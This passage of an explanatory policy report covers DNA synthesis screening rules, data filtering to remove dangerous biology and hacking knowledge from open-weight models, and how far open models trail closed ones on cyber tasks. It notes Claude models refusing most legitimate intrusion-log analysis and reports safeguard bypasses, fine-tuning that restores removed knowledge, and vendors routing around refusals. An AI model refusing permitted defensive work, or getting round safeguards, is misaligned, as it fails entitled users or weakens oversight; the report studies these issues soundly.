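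*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants honest customers to be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily. If IBBIS's count is roughly right, the first goal would require about eight times as many companies to screen as do so now.

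Experts disagree about how much this effort is worth. Some regard screening requirements as mostly symbolic, because universities and funders already oversee the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. Others point out that building a virus takes practical skills as well as DNA. But AI models may make those skills less of a barrier, and neither argument applies to a skilled person working outside the usual institutions. Zakaria and colleagues cite cost-benefit studies for the UK and the EU that favored screening.

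### From a funding condition to a legal duty

The obvious solution to the competition problem is to make every company screen. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research center, suggested an indirect way to do this. Federally funded scientists buy a large share of the DNA sold in the US, so the government could require them to buy only from companies that screen.

The White House adopted this idea in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). To sell to federally funded researchers, a supplier had to attest that it followed the framework. Two agencies were supposed to develop standards and tests, but they had not produced them by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order behind the framework. The funding condition was due to start on April 26, 2025. On May 5, the order on biological research rescinded the framework and called for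 a replacement within 90 days.

The replacement took 18 months, and some researchers were unsure which rules applied in the meantime. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy that relies much less on attestation. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must use NIST-verified screening tools, check their customers and report flagged orders. The tools' operators must also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities. NIST will test the tools and the suppliers by trying to get past their controls. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published comparable tests of how well they vet customers.

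The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which must refuse any job that a verified tool has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases.

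CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that HHS will keep a public list of approved suppliers. The list will help researchers comply but also make it easier to see which suppliers have not been approved. This conflicts with another of Sentinel Bio's goals, which is to keep attackers uncertain about which companies might accept a dangerous order.

Several experts welcomed the policy but saw gaps in it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article based on a report in Science, describes Esvelt's concern that the policy does not cover sequences shorter than 50 letters. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried about the many benchtop machines already in use, which the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to replace or buy back. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubted whether NIST would get enough money for all its new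 work. A funding shortfall could undermine the policy's main improvement, since suppliers cannot use verified tools until NIST has verified some.

The policy applies only to people who receive federal money, which is its largest gap. Private funding supports an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that also serves federally funded customers may screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

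#### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can close this gap completely. In early 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules for all companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers in the US. These companies would have to screen orders and verify anyone who ordered a dangerous sequence, regardless of who paid for the order.

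Support for a law requiring screening is unusually broad. Major US suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market, which would impose the same costs on their less careful competitors. In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, reported in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). But Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that badly designed rules could protect large companies from competition, because they can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

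The House has a similar bill. In November, when neither bill had become law, NTI urged Congress to combine the two and pass the combined bill early in the next session. If they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

#### The UK and the European Union

The UK published screening guidance in October 2024. It covers suppliers and customers, and asks suppliers to have customers update their information every 18 months. The guidance is voluntary, so British suppliers that follow it face the same competitive problem as those in the US.

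The European Commission proposed a stronger system in December 2025. Under its Biotech Act, every business that sells synthetic DNA in the EU would have to screen orders. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expected the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

Mandatory rules in large markets would also affect suppliers elsewhere. US buyers make about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a US law could therefore reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. The law would do less in places that depend on suppliers that don't sell to the US. Researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS in interviews that the companies they used did little or no screening.

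## Open-weight models and the removal of dangerous knowledge

Access tiers work only while a developer keeps its model on computers it controls. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer choose the users, see what they do or block their requests. A developer that wants to keep a dangerous ability from the public therefore has to publish a variant that lacks it. Developers usually make such a variant by leaving certain material out of the training data.

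### What ends when the weights are public

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can never again improve that model's safeguards as people find weaknesses. After Fable's safeguards were bypassed in June, Anthropic could add a new classifier for all users. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

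There are also good reasons to publish weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to the developer, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai warned that its GLM-5.3 model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed publishing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. Their advantage ended when the weights were published, and two weeks is short compared with the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw.

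GLM-5.3's safeguards seem weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic report that they could bypass the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai. But AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, found a similar problem in Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with exploit development and offensive operations, and that its safeguards did not block either.

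### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took a different approach with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on October 23, 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. It also trained a version without these cuts and compared the models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

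| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro best shows what the removal did. The released version failed 19% of tasks, twice the other version's 9.5%, but it still solved about nine tasks for every ten that the other version solved.

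K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training. That training raised the score by about 48 percentage points, and would have raised it by about 57 without the removal of dangerous knowledge. The removal therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement, and the public got a model far better at hacking than the one it had before.

The effect was probably small because exploiting a software flaw takes general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A model that understands software this well can probably work out much of an attack without having read about similar ones. Removing enough training data to prevent this could make the model much worse at ordinary programming.

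By its own figures, Moonshot achieved its stated aim. The released model scored below DeepSeek's, while the version without the cuts would have set a new high for open-weight models. However, an attacker who wants the strongest free model can download DeepSeek's. Moonshot faces the same problem as a careful DNA supplier whose rejected customers can order from a careless one.

Moonshot designed and ran the test itself. The scores do not measure how much of the lost ability would return if users trained the model further, which matters more for an open-weight model than its score on release day. They also do not measure how much the removal hinders defenders, who need many of the same skills and have no version of K3.1 Pro with the material left in.

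### Biological models without viral data

Developers more often leave out data when training specialized biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Such a model can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. This helps people who design vaccines, but it could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Scientists usually publish the weights of these models.

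The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Eukaryotes include animals, plants and fungi, so the exclusion covers every virus that infects people. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes the exclusion as deliberate. The makers of ESM3, a model trained on proteins, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the public version, ESM3-open.

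The exclusion made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but had little effect on its predictions for other proteins, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The loss of capability in Evo 2 is harder to measure because no version trained with the missing viruses exists for comparison.

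To make such a comparison, the researchers trained their own protein models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then checked the models' predictions against laboratory measurements of mutations. In the largest model, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average correlation with the measurements by 0.124 on 31 sets of viral data. The results on 186 sets of non-viral data hardly changed.

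Excluding viral data also had more effect in larger models. As the models grew, those trained without viral data gained only about 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins, compared with 99% on other proteins.

However, most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For several other families, it was small or uncertain. A developer therefore needs to check the specific viruses it is worried about, because the average score could fall even if the scores for those viruses barely change.

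Maiwald and colleagues also found that someone with the missing data and modest computing resources can undo this kind of exclusion.

A newer technique concentrates what a model learns about a dangerous subject in a small part of its parameters, which the developer can delete before release. The developer could then produce two variants from one training run, publishing the reduced one and offering the complete one through a controlled service to trusted users, such as vetted vaccine researchers.

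### The Deep Ignorance study

The most detailed public test of this approach in language models is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at AISI, the University of Oxford and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. It examined whether a model never trained on text about dangerous biology would be harder to misuse than one trained on such text and then given safety training.

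The researchers first used another AI model to make a list of key terms from about 24,000 relevant documents. A simple program then searched the training data for these terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the training data without further review. A classifier checked the rest to separate worrying material from ordinary biology. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

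The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. It tested them with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. It also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on relevant text.

The filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the excluded subjects and no measured loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. This was more than ten times as much as models could withstand when developers added the safeguards after training.

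The result is a large improvement on weak alternatives but not a lasting barrier. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even this amount of training would be cheap today, although an attacker would also need suitable data and some technical skill.

A more serious limitation is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A model that reasons well could help a user understand and apply a paper that its developer had left out of training. Many current models can search the internet, so gaps in their knowledge matter less than they once did. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards, but none of the defenses they tested withstood a combination of attacks.

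The models were also weak by current standards. Even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the four-option questions correctly, and Kimi K3 has more than 400 times as many parameters. The study is good evidence that filtering can remove factual knowledge from a small model, but weaker evidence about whether filtering would stop a large one from working out the missing facts.

### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

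A developer that publishes weights has to consider the variants that other people will make from them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's assessment of how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a capable attacker specialized it in biology or hacking.

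To find out, OpenAI made such versions itself and compared them with OpenAI o3, a closed model it had rated below High in both areas. The specialized versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3. OpenAI also compared them with other developers' open-weight models and found that gpt-oss might be slightly more capable in biology but did not substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

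OpenAI was right to assess the model this way, because it would have learned little about what an attacker could turn the model into by testing only the version it planned to publish. But the results depend on how hard OpenAI tried and on the methods it had in 2025. People can still download gpt-oss and apply better methods to it, so a developer of open-weight models should leave a wider margin below its capability threshold than it would for a closed model.

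The comparison with o3 is also more useful than the one with other open-weight models, because those models set a baseline that changes over time, like the one in Anthropic's scale for bypasses. Moonshot's aim of not pushing the limits has the same weakness, since DeepSeek or another competitor can raise those limits at any time.

### Managed access to biological tools and data

Biological models are often small enough for a university laboratory to train and share, so rules written for large AI companies may not cover them. NTI recommends matching the controls on each tool to its risk. Under that approach, a model that predicts the structure of ordinary proteins could remain public, while one that could help redesign a virus might be available only to vetted users through an online service.

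Someone has to decide which tools are risky enough to restrict. In 2025, RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, took a step towards that with their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, which compares tools by their potential for misuse. Rating tools before choosing controls should keep most tools open.

Vetting users would burden the laboratories that make the riskier tools. A company like OpenAI can pay staff to review applications, but a small research group may find it easier to publish its weights or withhold the model. A shared service could run the restricted tools for many laboratories, much as IBBIS already checks people who want sensitive data from Microsoft's study of DNA screening.

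Yassif supports controls on the most sensitive training data. These controls could make data exclusions last longer, because restoring a missing ability is much harder without the data that was left out. They would do little about viral sequences that scientists have already published, since copies are widely available. They would be more useful for new data, such as measurements of which mutations make a pathogen spread more easily. They would need to be narrow, because scientists in many countries need to share data quickly during an outbreak.

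### Whether open models make access tiers pointless

Many people doubt that restricting closed models is worthwhile when open-weight models with similar abilities soon follow. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) has warned that AI's offensive hacking abilities can no longer be kept from malicious people. Lawfare agrees, arguing that open-weight models are already extremely useful for attacks.

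#### How long the delay lasts

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimate uses an index that combines several tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, which puts it between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models scored 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

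In July, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In its tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer simulations.

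The two estimates are closer than they look. AISI compares release dates, while Epoch AI counted back from October, well after Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. By release date, GLM-5.3 was about five months behind. The gap in general ability may be smaller still. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3.

Closed models have also continued to improve. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved AISI's hardest simulated attack in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. If open-weight models remain five to seven months behind, one could match GPT-6 Astra between February and April 2027. This estimate is rough because past gaps do not show whether open-weight developers can repeat the latest advances.

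#### What defenders can do with it

By late September, less than six months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived. This was slightly sooner than Anthropic had expected, but Glasswing partners had used the delay to find thousands of serious flaws. Without the delay, they might have had to find those flaws at the same time as attackers.

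This is a good reply to the claim that restrictions are pointless, but it depends on how quickly people repair the flaws, and Glasswing's backlog shows how slow that can be. Publishing a fix is not enough either, because it can reveal the flaw to attackers before users have installed the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users. A few months' delay therefore helps an organization that updates its software within days much more than a hospital that takes a year.

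Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, thinks people exaggerate what the delay prevents. He argues that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden change in the kind of risk. As evidence, he says little seemed to change in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

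Critical flaws then appeared in widely used software, in a wave that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. His evidence is also weaker than it seems, because by the time GLM-5.3 was available, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months and warnings about such models had been public for just as long. A quiet September after that preparation doesn't show that an open release in April would have been equally quiet.

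#### Defenders who switch to open models

Restrictions can also push defenders towards the open-weight models that attackers use. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, its staff had 17,600 intrusion logs to analyze. Claude Opus and Fable refused most of their requests, so the team used GLM-5.2 on its own computers. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that security companies are now designing products that can switch to another model when one refuses. In July, 15 of them formed an alliance that has proposed a common design for switching models.

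Refusals are one reason to use several models, and another is that each model misses many flaws. In tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks, no model found more than 40% of the flaws, and the leading models found surprisingly different ones. Much of the other evidence comes from companies that sell security products, and it doesn't show how many defenders have stopped using closed models.

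A developer gains little safety by refusing a defender who can do the same work with GLM-5.2, and it loses the chance to monitor that work. Developers should relax restrictions on abilities that open-weight models already offer and save the strictest vetting for what only their newest models can do. They would have to review which abilities belong in each group every few months as open-weight models improve.

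This argument applies less well to biology. The estimates of the gap concern cybersecurity, and AISI warns against generalizing its results to other abilities. A software maker can also remove a flaw for everyone who installs an update, but nobody can quickly make a population immune to a new virus. Defenders in biology would have to use a delay for slower work, such as developing vaccines and improving DNA screening, so each additional month may help them more.
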